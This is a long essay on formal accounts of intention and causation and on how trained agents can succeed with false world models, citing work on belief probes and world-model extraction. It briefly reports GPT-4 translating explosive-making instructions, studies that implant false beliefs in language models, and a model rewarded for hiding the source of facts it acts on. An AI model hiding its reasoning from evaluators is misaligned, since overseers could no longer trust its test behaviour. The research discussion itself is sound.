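A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. Each equation states how the value of one variable depends on the values of others. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, uses an example with two children and a bottle. The first child throws a rock and breaks the bottle. The second child is waiting with another rock, and would have thrown it if the first had not. Three variables are enough, each with the value 1 if the event happens and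 0 if it does not:

- Second = 1 − First (the second child throws only if the first does not)
- Broken = 1 if First = 1 or Second = 1, and otherwise 0

The value of First comes from outside the model. To see what would have happened if the first child had not thrown, we set First to 0, whatever its real cause, and work through the equations again. Second becomes 1, so Broken is still 1. The bottle would have broken anyway, but the first child clearly broke it.

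Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore use a more careful definition of causation. An event is an actual cause of a result if:

1. both of them happened;
2. the result would not have happened if the event had been different while certain other variables, possibly none, kept the values they really had;
3. the event contains nothing superfluous. (Dropping a lit cigarette can cause a fire, but dropping it and sneezing is not a further cause.)

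The second child did not throw. If we hold Second at 0 and change First to 0, the bottle stays whole, so the first child's throw is an actual cause of the breakage.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in distinguishing three kinds of question. Correlations are enough for predictions. To work out the effect of an intervention, one also has to know which variables cause which. One needs equations only to work out what would have happened on an occasion already observed if something had been different.

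### Commitment to a sequence of actions

*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) uses a logic of beliefs, goals and time instead of causal models. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005) summarises this logic. Cohen and Levesque's basic notion is a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal if she wants something to be true later, believes it is not true now, and will not stop wanting it until she believes it has come true or never will.

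An intention is a persistent goal of a special kind. Roughly, an agent intends a result if she has a persistent goal of having done some sequence of actions that ends with the result, where two things were true just before she began:

1. She believed that she was about to do something that would end with the result.
2. Her goals did not rule out that the particular sequence she went on to do would end with the result.

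The nephew satisfies the first condition when he sets out, because he believes he is about to drive to the house and kill his uncle. Instead, he loses control of the car and hits someone. If that sequence does not lead to his uncle's death in any of the futures he has chosen to pursue, the second condition fails. The death then does not fulfil his intention, although it is the result he wanted. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also think that Cohen and Levesque need the second condition for cases like the nephew's.

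However, the condition is easy to meet because a single future is enough. Suppose the nephew knows that he drives badly when he is upset, and has thought, with some pleasure, that he might hit his uncle in the lane. The same collision could then fulfil his intention, even though he would have had no more control over the car.

Susie meets both conditions. She believes that she is about to smoke and that Joe will then be annoyed, and she does smoke. She also has no goal that rules out tapping the box, if the sequence includes it. Joe is annoyed at the end, so by this definition events fulfil her intention. The definition cannot distinguish the smoke from the tapping as the cause of his annoyance because, as Creel points out, the logic contains no causal links between actions and facts. It represents only whether a result is true after a sequence of actions.

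Munindar Singh showed another way in which the theory links goals to results too easily. Cohen and Levesque had proved that a persistent goal eventually comes true if the agent never wrongly believes that it has come true and never gives it up as impossible. Singh supposed that his goal was for Helmut Kohl, the former German chancellor, to be on top of Mount Everest. If Singh never wrongly believed that Kohl was there and never gave up the goal as impossible, the theorem implied that Kohl would get there, even if neither of them tried to make it happen.

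Singh also found that, under the definition, an agent cannot intend an action she has just completed, because a persistent goal must be something she believes is not yet the case. Susie could not put out one cigarette and immediately intend to smoke another. Creel fixes this by making the expected outcome part of the intention, so a farmer can intend to plant alfalfa two seasons in a row for the sake of two harvests. This helps with repeated actions, but it would not change the result in Susie's case, because her expectation about Joe also comes true.

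### Intention as the reason for acting

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner begin with an agent who is uncertain how the world works. She considers several causal models possible and gives each a probability. She also has a utility for each way things could turn out, which is a number that measures how much she would like it. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probabilities. They then define three kinds of intention:

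- **Intending an action.** An agent who did something intended to do it if she had at least one alternative and did not expect any alternative to be better.
- **Intending to affect a variable.** She did it in order to affect a variable if she would have had no reason to prefer it to the alternatives, had something else guaranteed the value that her action would give the variable.
- **Intending an outcome.** She intended a particular outcome if she meant to affect the variable in question, thought the outcome possible, and preferred it to the other values she thought possible.

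They illustrate the idea of a guarantee with a man who plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is going to have lunch with Sibella. The man would not plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant it if Sibella were. He therefore intends to kill Rufus and not Sibella. In another version, he wants both of them dead and would plant the bomb even to kill just one. A guarantee of one death would then still leave him a reason to plant it, so the definition allows several variables to be fixed together, as long as none of them is superfluous.

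The nephew fails the condition for an intended action. Suppose that his uncle's death has a utility of 100 for him, that hitting a stranger has a utility of −50, and that he thinks there is one chance in ten thousand that the pedestrian is his uncle. The expected utility of running the man over is then about −50, and the expected utility of missing him is 0. Because he expected missing the pedestrian to be better, he did not intend to run him over. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that he did not intend his uncle to die when he ran the pedestrian over.

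This works only because the nephew would rather not hit strangers. If he didn't mind hitting one and it wouldn't even delay him, the tiny chance that the pedestrian was his uncle would make the collision slightly better than missing, and the comparison would no longer exclude it. One could reply that he had no alternative once he had lost control, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say of Davidson's climber at the moment he let go. That gives the right answer, but the person who builds the model decides what the options were. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that someone who acts with a gun to his head acts intentionally only if the model includes the option of refusing and being shot.

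Susie's case needs four variables. Smoking is 1 if she smokes, Fumes is 1 if the smoke reaches Joe, Tapping is 1 if he hears the box, and Annoyed is 1 if he is annoyed. Her model differs from the true one in a single equation:

| | Susie's model | True model |
|---|---|---|
| Fumes | = Smoking | = Smoking |
| Tapping | = Smoking | = Smoking |
| Annoyed | = Fumes | = Tapping |

Let Joe's annoyance be worth 10 to her, and let each cigarette cost her 1, since she does not enjoy smoking. She then expects 9 from smoking and 0 from not smoking, so she intends to smoke. To see what she intends to affect by it, one guarantees each result in turn and works out what she would then expect from not smoking:

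| Guarantee | Not smoking is then worth | Smoking is worth | Does she smoke in order to affect this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe is annoyed | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| Smoke reaches Joe | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| Joe hears the box | 0 | 9 | No |

By these definitions, Susie intends to annoy Joe and intends the smoke to reach him, but does not intend the tapping. This is a good description of what she has in mind when she lights the cigarette. But every number comes from her own model and would be the same if Joe really did hate smoke. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call intending an outcome a prospective notion because it depends on what the agent believes before she acts.

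They treat causation as a separate, retrospective ingredient of moral responsibility, but combining it with intention does not fully describe Susie's success. She intended to annoy Joe, and her smoking is an actual cause of his annoyance, since he would not have been annoyed without it. Yet the annoyance did not come about in the way she intended.

### Intention in the agent's own model

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) keeps the idea of a guarantee but applies it to particular outcomes in particular settings. A setting fixes everything that the model leaves to chance. The paper's example is a program that recommends videos and earns a reward when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the program its highest reward whatever it recommended. The paper shows that by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the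 program intends the user to watch only when she is asleep, because that is the best outcome it considers possible. Ward and colleagues' own definition counts a setting only if the guarantee makes a difference there, which excludes the setting where the user is asleep.

They also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, in their sense, then the agent's decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. The nephew's case shows why it matters whose model one uses. In his model, the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, represented by separate variables, and hitting the pedestrian does nothing to his uncle. He therefore cannot intend to kill his uncle by hitting the pedestrian, and he has no other reason to want to hit him. If he had believed the true model, in which they are the same person, running the man over would have been a good way to get what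 he wanted. So in this account the killing is unintended because the nephew is mistaken about who is in the road.

Susie's belief about Joe is also mistaken, but her own model contains a path from smoking to his annoyance. By this definition she intentionally causes the annoyance on evenings when he would not otherwise have been annoyed. Following Hal Ashton's work on intent in algorithms, Ward and colleagues require that intent not depend on success. This is reasonable, since a man whose bomb fails to explode still intended to kill. They also say they are defining the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from intentional action. Susie is therefore not a counterexample to their definition, which is not meant to compare her model with the true one.

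It is hard to find out what model an artificial agent uses, so Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour. An agent intends an outcome if it acts differently when that outcome is guaranteed. They apply this to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of one agent, it still went to the end of the level. By the behavioural definition, it had not intended to get the coin, though it had collected coins throughout its training. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, no longer headed for the end of the level in the same test, so it did intend to get the coin.

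The two definitions are equivalent for an agent that is robustly optimal, meaning that it would choose the best policy under every possible intervention, and that changes its policy only for a strictly better one. Susie is not robustly optimal. Suppose that her friend Tess, who knows about the tapping, also taps a box only when she smokes and finds cigarettes just as unpleasant. Each woman learns in advance what an observer has guaranteed:

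| Guarantee | Best choice in the true model | Tess | Susie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe is annoyed | Not to smoke | Does not smoke | Does not smoke |
| Smoke reaches Joe | To smoke | Smokes | Does not smoke |
| Joe hears the box | Not to smoke | Does not smoke | Smokes |

If someone else's smoke reaches Joe, Susie thinks the job is done and leaves the cigarettes in her bag, so under the behavioural definition she intends the smoke to reach him. Under the belief-based definition, calculated from the true model, she would instead intend the tapping. The theorem rules out this disagreement by assuming that the agent always makes the best choice. No agent can do that if its plan depends on a false belief, so the theorem does not cover success through false belief. The behavioural definition is still useful here because the guarantees, unlike a record of her successes, reveal which route Susie relies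 on.

A guarantee can also change what the agent believes, which makes the result harder to interpret. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives, because it changed its behaviour once he already knew. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, just as the nephew did not connect the pedestrian with his uncle. Alternatively, it may have recognised them from the start, and the mention of C-4 may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness.

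### A test of the route

Cohen and Levesque's logic has no causes in it, and the other two accounts use causal models mainly to work out the agent's reasons. None of them compares the route by which Joe came to be annoyed with the route that Susie believed in. One could make the comparison with path-specific effects, which researchers in causal inference use to measure how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate step. The following test illustrates the idea and is not an established definition:

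1. Write the agent's model as a graph and pick out a planned link, which is a variable on the path from her action to her goal.
2. Write the true model as a graph that contains the same link.
3. In the true model, leave the action as it was, but hold the planned link at the value it would have had without the action.
4. Work out whether the goal still comes about. If it does, it did not depend on the planned link.

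Susie's graph runs from Smoking to Fumes to Annoyed, so her planned link is Fumes. Without the smoking, Fumes would have been 0, so we imagine that she smokes as usual while a powerful fan carries all the smoke away from Joe. In the true model, Tapping is still 1, so Joe is still annoyed and Susie fails the test. Tess's planned link is Tapping. If she smokes but Joe cannot hear the box, he stays calm, so she passes.

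The test distinguishes the two women even on evenings with a box, when they succeed equally often. Its result also depends only on what happened last Tuesday, and no longer on which packets the kiosk might have sold her.

There is a complication if Joe minds more than one thing. One can then ask a further question, which is whether the planned link would have been enough without the action. Suppose that Susie does not smoke, but someone else's smoke reaches Joe. This is the guarantee from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, applied to the true model instead of hers. The two questions together distinguish four possible Joes:

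| What annoys Joe | Susie smokes, but no smoke reaches him | Susie does not smoke, but smoke reaches him |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tapping | Annoyed | Calm |
| Only the smoke | Calm | Annoyed |
| Either of them | Annoyed | Annoyed |
| Only both together | Calm | Calm |

If the smoke and the tapping are each enough to annoy Joe, Susie fails the original test, since the tapping would have annoyed him without the smoke. That seems too harsh, because her belief that smoke annoys Joe is true and she has only overlooked a second reason why the plan works. The bottle example raises the same problem, since a backup hides a real cause there too. A more lenient test would require the planned link to be at least part of an actual cause of the result. Susie passes this test under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, because the smoke and the tapping together cause Joe's annoyance and neither is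 a superfluous part of that cause. She would fail only if Joe minded the tapping but not the smoke.

The nephew fails both versions. He planned to reach the house and attack his uncle there, but he never arrived. If we hold the attack at the value it would have had without the drive, his uncle still dies in the road. The climber, however, passes. If his action is loosening his grip and the planned link is the rope slipping away, then holding the rope in place leaves him with the weight, so the result did depend on the planned link. The problem in his case arose before the movement, but the graph starts with the movement, so a complete account of intentional action would need something more to cover it.

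Nobody can apply the test to Susie just by watching her, because smoke and tapping always occur together when she has a box. Someone has to intervene with a fan or a soft packet to separate them. Even then, on Hammond and colleagues' scheme, one needs the equations to answer a question like what would have happened last Tuesday.

### Which variables to include

The verdict also depends on how finely the graphs divide up the route. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this for their own definitions with a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. Someone can pull a lever that sends it round a loop, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches the five. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, whoever pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, that person intends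 to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the coarser model is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

One could make Susie pass in a similar way. If a single variable, Disturbance, stands for everything about her smoking that reaches Joe, both graphs run from Smoking to Disturbance to Annoyed. Joe would be calm without the disturbance, so she passes. Leaving out only the tapping would not help her, because the true model would then connect Smoking directly to Annoyed, and Joe would still be annoyed when the fan took the smoke away. The result therefore depends on whether the smoke has its own variable.

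A graph can also be too detailed. Suppose Joe does mind the smoke, but because of how it looks, while Susie thinks he minds the smell. If the graph has separate variables for smell and sight, she counts as failing, even though she may not care which one bothers him. This is another form of the matching account's problem with detail.

The builders of London's sewers expected to reduce cholera by a different route from the one that worked, and a graph of intermediate detail can show where the two differ. Both routes went through the removal of the sewage, but the builders expected this to help by removing the smell, when in fact it helped by making the drinking water cleaner. The test can be applied to one link at a time. If the sewers had been built but the sewage had stayed, people would have gone on catching cholera, so the result depended on removing the sewage. It did not depend on removing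 the smell, because there would still have been less cholera if only the smell had stayed. Whether the builders fought cholera in the way they intended depends on which links must match their expectations, and the graph does not show which ones must.

The agent's behaviour can help decide which variables to include. Susie would stop smoking if someone else's smoke reached Joe, so the smoke should have its own variable. If she would act the same way whether he minded the smell or the sight, the model can leave out that distinction. This test works less well when an agent has several reasons for an action. If Susie also enjoyed cigarettes, she would keep smoking whatever effects an observer guaranteed, so her behaviour would not show how she thought smoking affected Joe.

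The choice of comparison also matters. "Without the smoking" could mean that Susie sits quietly, or that she does something else to annoy Joe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose which alternatives count. In one of their examples, a man chooses between two jobs with the same pay and takes the one that will impress his girlfriend. Compared with having no job, he takes it both to earn money and to impress her, but compared with the other job, he takes it only to impress her. Likewise, if Susie's only alternative were to sit beside Joe while somebody else smoked, the smoke would reach him either way. Holding the smoke at the value it would have had without her smoking would then change nothing, so the test could not show whether the result depended on the smoke.

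The true graph is easy to check for the robot that presses a useless button to get through a door. An engineer can disconnect the button, let the robot press it, and see that the door still opens. The graph of the robot's beliefs is harder to get, because nobody wrote down the robot's model of the door, and that model may not contain anything that clearly counts as a belief about the button.

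## How a trained agent can succeed with a false model of the world

The robot at the door succeeds through a false belief only if it has beliefs, and it isn't obvious that a trained network has any. Calling something a world model doesn't settle whether it has beliefs. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for video generators, learned simulators and much else, and that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. A model that leaves out the colour of the door is incomplete, but it is false only if it misrepresents something about the door.

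### What would count as a false belief

Some definitions of belief refer only to behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which asks whether agents built on language models have minds, quotes Robert Stalnaker's 1984 definition, by which someone believes a proposition if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires in a world where it and her other beliefs were true. This definition allows false beliefs. Pressing the button would get the robot through the door if the button worked, so the robot can count as believing that it works. But pressing it also gets the robot through the door in the actual world, so the robot's behaviour at this door doesn't show which belief it has. To tell, we would need to know what it would do at a door where it could reach the button without standing on the plate.

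One can ask a language model what it believes. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) follows Eric Schwitzgebel in crediting a model with a belief if, when asked directly, it consistently gives answers that agree with that belief. The weakness of this criterion is that a model may answer one way and act another. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test whether models' answers match their decisions. They start from interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

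Smolin and Wilder gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas. In one area the models had to judge whether a patient needed a test for chronic kidney disease, and in another whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf. Each case came with 16 different prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder tried to summarise a model's 16 responses to a case with a single number between 0 and 1, its degree of belief. They inferred this number from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest, allowing only simple relationships. For example, the chance of recommending the test had to rise with the degree of belief that the patient was ill. For the most capable models, the predictions put responses in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, which often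 responded differently to the same choice when the prompt described it as a bet.

A high score shows that a model's responses are consistent with one another, whether or not they are correct. A model that regularly mistook healthy patients for ill ones, and acted accordingly, could score as well as an accurate one, so the test allows for false beliefs. But as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

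Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model, and propose looking inside it. Researchers do this with probes, which are small programs trained to read some fact off a network's internal activity. Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

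- **Accuracy.** On settled questions that the model ought to get right, the representation is mostly correct.
- **Coherence.** It stays consistent when someone rewords, negates or combines sentences.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading it works across different subjects.
- **Use.** The model relies on it to produce its output.

Coherence is hard to achieve. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that judged common facts with more than 80 per cent accuracy. When they added negated sentences to the test, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent.

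The first requirement doesn't demand accuracy on every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein do want true beliefs to explain why the model performs well, and they see no point in calling a representation a belief if it tracks the truth poorly and its errors don't affect performance. But they compare attributing beliefs to a model to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one has to start by assuming that she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, before one can identify her mistakes. The robot may therefore be wrong about the button if it is right about the walls, the door and its own position.

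The requirement of use causes more trouble. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest checking whether the model performs better when its beliefs become true, or worse when someone flips the representation from true to false. When an agent succeeds through a false belief, this check can miss that the agent relies on it. If an engineer replaced the robot's belief about the button with the truth, the robot would no longer reach for the button, but it would still get through the door every time. To see that the robot had used the belief, she would have to look at what it does rather than how often it succeeds.

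Such cases also support the claim in *Representation in large language models* (2025) that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. According to the paper, the philosopher Harding thinks that representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure, so she requires that a representation could be mistaken. The paper rejects this requirement. The robot misrepresents the button and succeeds, and its false belief and the position of the plate together explain its success.

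Researchers can also deliberately give a model a false belief and then examine how the model behaves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on tens of thousands of invented documents written as if a falsehood were true, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model then used the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and defended it in arguments with another model. Stating the falsehood in a model's instructions also affected its behaviour, but the model tended to abandon the claim when challenged. The training worked less well for absurd claims. One model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

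Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept any fact that appears in a special tag in its instructions. On simple questions about facts that were not in the training data, the original model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag in 9% of responses. After training on 10,000 facts, it did so in 86%. They also decoded the model's internal activity and counted words such as "false" and "wrong", because the model might only have learned to go along with the tag. These words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact, but rarely in the trained one. Later, they rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the tag, and they warn that this makes its good behaviour on similar tests harder to trust.

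Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to this approach in the case of goals. They argue that a measurement of goals shows only how well an observer's framework fits the system. If a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, its behaviour may not show whether it wants this cheese, any cheese or just something yellow. Looking inside the system doesn't help, they say, because different systems can realise the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but another program trained to identify a network's task from its weights did no better than chance.

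The objection extends to beliefs, because observers attribute beliefs and goals together. A robot that presses a button might believe that the button opens the door, or it might have acquired a goal of pressing buttons. The experiment is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, because it used raw weights and very simple networks. Other researchers have had more success with internal activity. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes probes that read the board state from a network trained on Othello, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The conceptual argument is stronger. If all cheese is yellow, there may be no fact about whether the mouse wants cheese or yellow things, but an experimenter can dye the cheese and see whether the mouse still goes for it. Similarly, hypotheses that fit a robot's behaviour equally well at one door predict different behaviour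 at others, and an experimenter can test these predictions without settling what a belief is.

### Why training can leave the belief in place

An outcome reward is a training signal that depends only on the final result. It strengthens whatever led up to a success, including mistakes that did no harm.

Suppose a courier robot carries parcels from the lobby of an office building to a room on the far side. It can take a north corridor of 30 metres or a south corridor of 50. It earns 10 points for a delivery and loses one point for every 10 metres it travels, so it gets 7 points by the north corridor and 5 by the south. One robot has a correct map. A second robot's map wrongly shows the north corridor as 60 metres long and a locked gate at the end of the south corridor. Both robots choose the north corridor, but the second does so only because of the gate, since the south corridor looks shorter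 on its map.

Early in training, each robot sets off along the route its map recommends with probability *p* = 0.6. Otherwise it waits in the lobby until time runs out and gets nothing. A number θ, which training adjusts, fixes this probability:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θ))

After each delivery, a standard policy-gradient rule, which makes rewarded actions more probable, changes θ as follows:

change in θ = learning rate × reward × (1 − *p*)

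With a learning rate of 0.1, the first delivery adds 0.1 × 7 × 0.4 = 0.28 to θ, which raises *p* from 0.60 to about 0.66. After a wait the reward is 0, so θ stays the same. Both robots get the same figures, because the rule uses only the reward and the probability of the action taken. If they have the same luck, they finish training with the same θ and the same scores, and the second robot still has its false map. In a real network the map and the preference might share weights, in which case rewards would alter the map too. But they wouldn't particularly tend to correct it, since a delivery earns 7 points with any map that sends the robot down the north corridor.

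Comparing the map with experience and exploring could have corrected it. The second robot travels 30 metres on every delivery where its map shows 60, but the update ignores the difference. Many agents have a component that learns to predict what they will observe next, which would soon correct the length of the north corridor. It would not remove the gate from the map, because the robot never goes to look. If the robot sometimes took the south corridor, it would get through, but it could not tell from a reward of 5 that the way was open. To correct that part of the map, it would need both to make the trip and to have a way to compare the map with what it found there.

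Now suppose the building changes after training. Someone tells both robots about changes to the north corridor, but not to the south one.

| Building | Robot with the correct map | Robot with the false map |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | North, 7 points | North, 7 points |
| Repairs add 30 metres to the north corridor | South, 5 points | North, 4 points |
| The north corridor closes | South, 5 points | Stays in the lobby, 0 points |
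| The north corridor closes, and a real gate now blocks the far end of the south one | Goes to the gate and back, −10 points | Stays in the lobby, 0 points |

Because of its false map, the second robot loses one point in the second row and the whole delivery in the third. In the last row it does better than the other robot, because the building has changed to match its map. More deliveries in the original building would never have distinguished the two robots. As with Susie and the soft packets, we can tell them apart only in circumstances where their maps lead them to act differently.

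### Methods that tolerate error or use it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward. Some of its methods tolerate errors in the agent's model of the world, and some depend on them.

Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that an agent with limited resources should model only what helps it to plan. Such an agent estimates the value of each situation, meaning the total reward it can expect from there on, through calculations called Bellman updates. In simplified form:

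value of a situation = immediate reward + average value of the situations that may follow

The model gives the immediate reward and the probability of each possible next situation. Grimm calls two models value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions that assign values to situations if both models give the same update for every combination of policy and function.

A model can meet this condition and still be wrong. Suppose the courier's building has two lifts. The left one goes to the post room and the right one to the archive, but the robot's model has them the wrong way round. If a ride subtracts 1 point and each room is worth 6, each lift is worth 5 in both the true model and the false one. The mistake makes no difference until the rooms differ in value. If the archive's value rises to 10, the right lift is really worth 9 and the left one 5, but the robot's model has these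 figures reversed, so the robot takes the left lift and ends up in the post room.

The set of value functions therefore determines which mistakes the method allows. Requiring the updates to agree when the archive is worth more would exclude the swapped lifts. Grimm argues that the principle underlies several successful systems, including MuZero, the DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go without starting from a model of their rules. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the benefit as being able to ignore aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task. That suggests omissions more than mistakes, but a model that swaps the lifts can meet the condition as easily as one that leaves out the wallpaper.

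R-MAX, an algorithm that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, starts with a deliberately false model. Until the agent has tried an action in a given place a set number of times, the model represents that action as leading to the highest possible reward. The agent plans as if this were true, so it tries unfamiliar actions unless it already knows of something as good. After enough tries, the algorithm replaces the optimistic entry with what the agent observed.

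An R-MAX courier would start with a map that assigned the maximum reward to both corridors. It would therefore try the south corridor, find it ordinary and correct the map. If the south corridor were the shorter one, the robot would discover this by acting on a false belief. The imaginary gate is harder to correct because it is a pessimistic error, which keeps the robot away from the evidence against it. Optimism is a poor policy near an open stairwell, though, because the first attempt could destroy the robot.

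Hindsight relabelling changes the goal recorded for a past attempt. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced a version of it in 2017 as hindsight experience replay. An agent that must reach a particular goal may fail for a long time and learn nothing, since every attempt gets a reward of zero. Their method stores each attempt a second time with a different goal, such as the place where the agent ended up, and calculates the reward as if the agent had been trying to get there. If the courier sets out for room 12, takes a wrong turn and arrives at room 14, the second record counts as a successful trip to room 14.

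This treats an accidental result as if it had been the goal, which does no harm for many purposes. If the same turns always lead from the lobby to room 14, the robot can learn a correct route from the record, whatever it was trying to do at the time.

The lesson can be false when chance affected the outcome. Suppose a faulty lift button for floor 3 takes the robot to floor 3 nine times in ten and to floor 5 the other time. Whenever the robot presses 3 and arrives at floor 5, relabelling adds a record in which the robot's goal was floor 5 and pressing 3 achieved it. Relabelled records never include failures, so pressing 3 looks like a perfect way to reach floor 5, although it works only one time in ten. Ordinary records of attempts to reach floor 5 would correct this only if they included times when the robot pressed 3 and failed.

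### How accurate a successful agent's model has to be

The courier has one simple task, so its ability to succeed with a bad map may be unsurprising. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found something similar on a larger scale in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The transformers' next turn was valid nearly 100 per cent of the time, and they usually found the shortest route between two points.

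Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the street map that the directions implied. It looked little like Manhattan and included flyovers and streets with physically impossible orientations. When they introduced detours, the transformers' route planning broke down.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to explain why checking one turn at a time can miss such errors. Players drop discs into seven columns, and a move is legal if the column isn't full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. They therefore compared longer continuations. Two routes that end at the same intersection should allow the same onward journeys, while two that end at different intersections should differ in at least one onward journey they allow. The transformers often got these comparisons wrong.

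It is less clear that the transformers had a false belief about Manhattan. The map is a reconstruction from their output, and it would probably be too incoherent to count as a belief by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard. The experiment is better evidence that an agent can succeed without a true map than that it can succeed by relying on a false one.

A follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), tests for world models by giving a trained network a little new information and seeing how it extrapolates. If a network trained on planetary orbits had learned Newton's laws, for example, its extrapolations should fit Newtonian forces. Networks trained on Othello tended to extrapolate according to which moves were legal next. Different boards can allow the same next moves, so a network can predict those moves correctly without distinguishing the boards. The paper also found that networks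 that did better on these tests did better on new tasks that depended on the same world model.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result that seems to point the other way. They show that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from its policy alone. The theorem makes several assumptions:

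1. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can observe them fully, and their rules do not change over time.
2. The agent can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions to choose from.
3. The agent's policy takes a goal and the history so far to a single action.
4. For every goal made up of at most *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

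The proof offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. In a simple illustration, a robot may try to make a sticky door open at most six times in ten attempts, or more than six times. If the robot is competent, its choice shows which outcome is more likely, and further choices with different numbers narrow down how often the door opens. Longer goals allow finer comparisons. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the extracted model's error is at most

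√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, this gives:

| Longest goals the agent can handle | Largest error when *P* = 0.5 | Largest error when *P* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 steps | 0.24 | 0.047 |
| 101 steps | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| 1,001 steps | 0.024 | 0.005 |

The errors in the last column are large compared with a probability of 0.01. An agent that handles goals of 101 steps could treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible and stay within the bound. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not learn about rare transitions, but these may be the ones that matter when a corridor unexpectedly closes.

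But when *P* is 0 or 1, the bound is zero, so in a building where nothing happens by chance, an agent that met all the conditions would have an exact map. The courier with the imaginary gate doesn't meet them, because it wouldn't try to deliver a parcel that could only go by the south corridor. The theorem also assumes fixed rules, so it doesn't cover what happens when the building changes.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not learn anything about the transition probabilities. This may help to reconcile their theorem with the taxi experiment, because choosing a valid next turn involves looking only one step ahead. The transformers could also plan whole routes, but nobody showed that they could achieve the range of goals the theorem requires, and their failure with detours suggests that they could not.

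The method can recover a world model even from agents that don't meet the theorem's conditions. In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound uninformative. The recovered model still had a low average error, as long as the agents did well on average at long goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to environments that the agent cannot fully observe.

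However, the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model it contains. Richens and colleagues say they cannot draw conclusions about what the agent knows or whether it plans with the model. The extracted model might therefore not be a belief by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. Richens and colleagues also describe a variant that comes closer to belief. If we assume that an agent acts almost optimally by its own model, true or false, the same method recovers that model. It would recover the false beliefs of an agent whose beliefs were consistent but false. But this variant assumes that the agent has such a model, which was the original question.

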